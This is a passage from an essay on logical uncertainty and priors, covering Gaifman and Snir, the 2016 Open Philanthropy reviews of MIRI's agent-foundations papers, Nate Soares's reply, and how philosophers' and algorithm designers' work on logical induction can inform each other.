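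Suppose a program can compute a prior over endless sequences of coin tosses. A second program can use it to print, before each toss, the result that is less likely under the prior given the sequence so far, or tails if there is a tie. Each new result at least halves the probability of the sequence, so after 20 tosses it is below one in a million, and the prior gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that the coin will follow this pattern forever. Yet the pattern is computable, because the second program needs only the prior and a comparison.

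To give every computable pattern some probability, we could list the programs that print an endless sequence and give the first a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. But no program can compute this prior, because no program can determine in every case whether a given program will print forever. We could still define the prior, and then use it to define a new pattern that it excludes.

Gaifman and Snir concluded that, for definable priors, we can always become less dogmatic by accepting more complexity. They also proved that, under general conditions, two people who are not dogmatic relative to each other will almost certainly approach agreement as evidence comes in. They took their framework to show that the Bayesian point of view is at least mathematically tenable. That answers a philosopher's worry, but an algorithm designer can't use a prior that no program can compute. Logical inductors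 avoid this problem only partly, because a program can compute their prices on any given day, but the guarantee that an unrefuted sentence keeps a price above zero concerns the limit.

### The dispute over MIRI's research

In 2016 algorithm designers had to defend their own measure of success. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, was considering a grant to MIRI, which hoped that its work on reasoning would help make advanced AI safe. Twelve anonymous reviewers, eight outside experts and four technical advisers to the funder, assessed recent MIRI papers. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) includes reviews of the two papers that came just before logical induction. One paper described an algorithm whose credences respect known relations between unproved claims, and the other described a way to learn from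 computations whose results arrive after longer and longer delays.

The outside experts were mostly unimpressed. One pointed out that the first algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2^(2^n). For n = 5 that is about four billion steps, and for n = 7 more than 10^38. The same reviewer asked what assurance a decision maker would have if forced to stop the algorithm early, and suspected that no program could compute how far its current estimate was from the final one. Another wanted to see a natural example where the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones did not. A reviewer of the second paper thought it nearly self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a lack of it.

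One of the funder's advisers asked what this had to do with safety. The adviser thought that a system that misses some patterns can be safe if it is suitably unsure about what it can't prove. The adviser also thought that a system with MIRI's guarantee could be dangerous, because the guarantee allows it to be certain of something unproved as long as more computation would eventually correct that belief. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system is behaving reasonably, and gave the development of double Q-learning as an example of better research.

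Ordinary Q-learning trains a program by trial and error. The program values a situation by its highest estimate for any available action. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate averages 0.5, so the program systematically overestimates the situation's value. Double Q-learning corrects this by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it.

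MIRI's Nate Soares replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He said that MIRI was starting from ideals and working towards methods that can be computed, rather than looking for practical algorithms. One such ideal is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that considers every possible program and that no computer can carry out. A doubly exponential algorithm is progress by comparison because it is computable at all. Practical systems will use shortcuts, but he argued that a shortcut probably won't work well if the method it approximates wouldn't work.

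Soares also supplied the kind of example the reviewer had asked for. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these as separate claims, and then give zero probability to all of them being true. (If the axioms were independent and each had a credence of 0.99, the credence that a thousand of them were all true would be about one in 23,000.) An agent using such a method can't conditionalize on the axioms, so it can't reason about what follows from them. The algorithm in the first paper avoids this problem.

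Soares agreed that neither paper was very compelling alone, and said the interesting discovery was that the simple methods for the two tasks didn't fit together. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Before the reviews, he had given a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would find the first paper mediocre. He had also written that he would be surprised if anyone called the second paper's result incorrect. One reviewer did find gaps in its main proof, but thought they could probably be repaired. Soares admitted the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

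This is a good defence of the papers as steps towards something better, but it doesn't answer the adviser's main objection, which applies to logical inductors too, since their guarantees also concern the long run. Soares said that research like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but that the machine learning community was already well placed to do it. He traced the real disagreement to how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and to whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first.

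The success of neural networks since 2016 makes Soares's second hope look harder to fulfil, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because he also expected that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. One adviser agreed with him that methods we understand in theory are likely to be safer, but thought that the second paper contributed little to that understanding.

### What each group can use from the other

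Philosophers had left open where a person's credences should come from before she has a proof. Hacking and Garber let her choose them, within limits. The algorithms provide at least a partial answer: her credences should match the frequencies she has the resources to detect, as with the remote digits of π.

Designers also have a practical reason to share van Fraassen's complaint about Garber's turnstile. One of the reviewers noted that probabilities over mathematical statements have to be 0 or 1 only if they are coherent. Soares replied that we can name one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave them unrelated, but that such names are only labels and won't help anyone reason about logic. Garber's "h entails e" is only slightly more than a label, since only (K*) connects it to h and e. A robot, unlike a calculator, has no user who can supply the missing meaning.

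Designers have borrowed from philosophers as well. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented logical induction under the philosophers' name for the problem, and its ban on exploitation by traders derives from the Dutch book. Designers could also borrow Hacking's axioms. The adviser who asked whether a fixed system is behaving reasonably was asking Hacking's question, and a program could partly check the answer his axioms give. For example, if the system has already proved that two sentences are incompatible, its credences in them must now add up to no more than 1.

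In theory, a designer could make a logical inductor obey Hacking's axioms for its first million days without losing any long-run guarantee, because changing its prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. It would then avoid the crudest errors on day 100, though many different sets of prices would satisfy the axioms that day.
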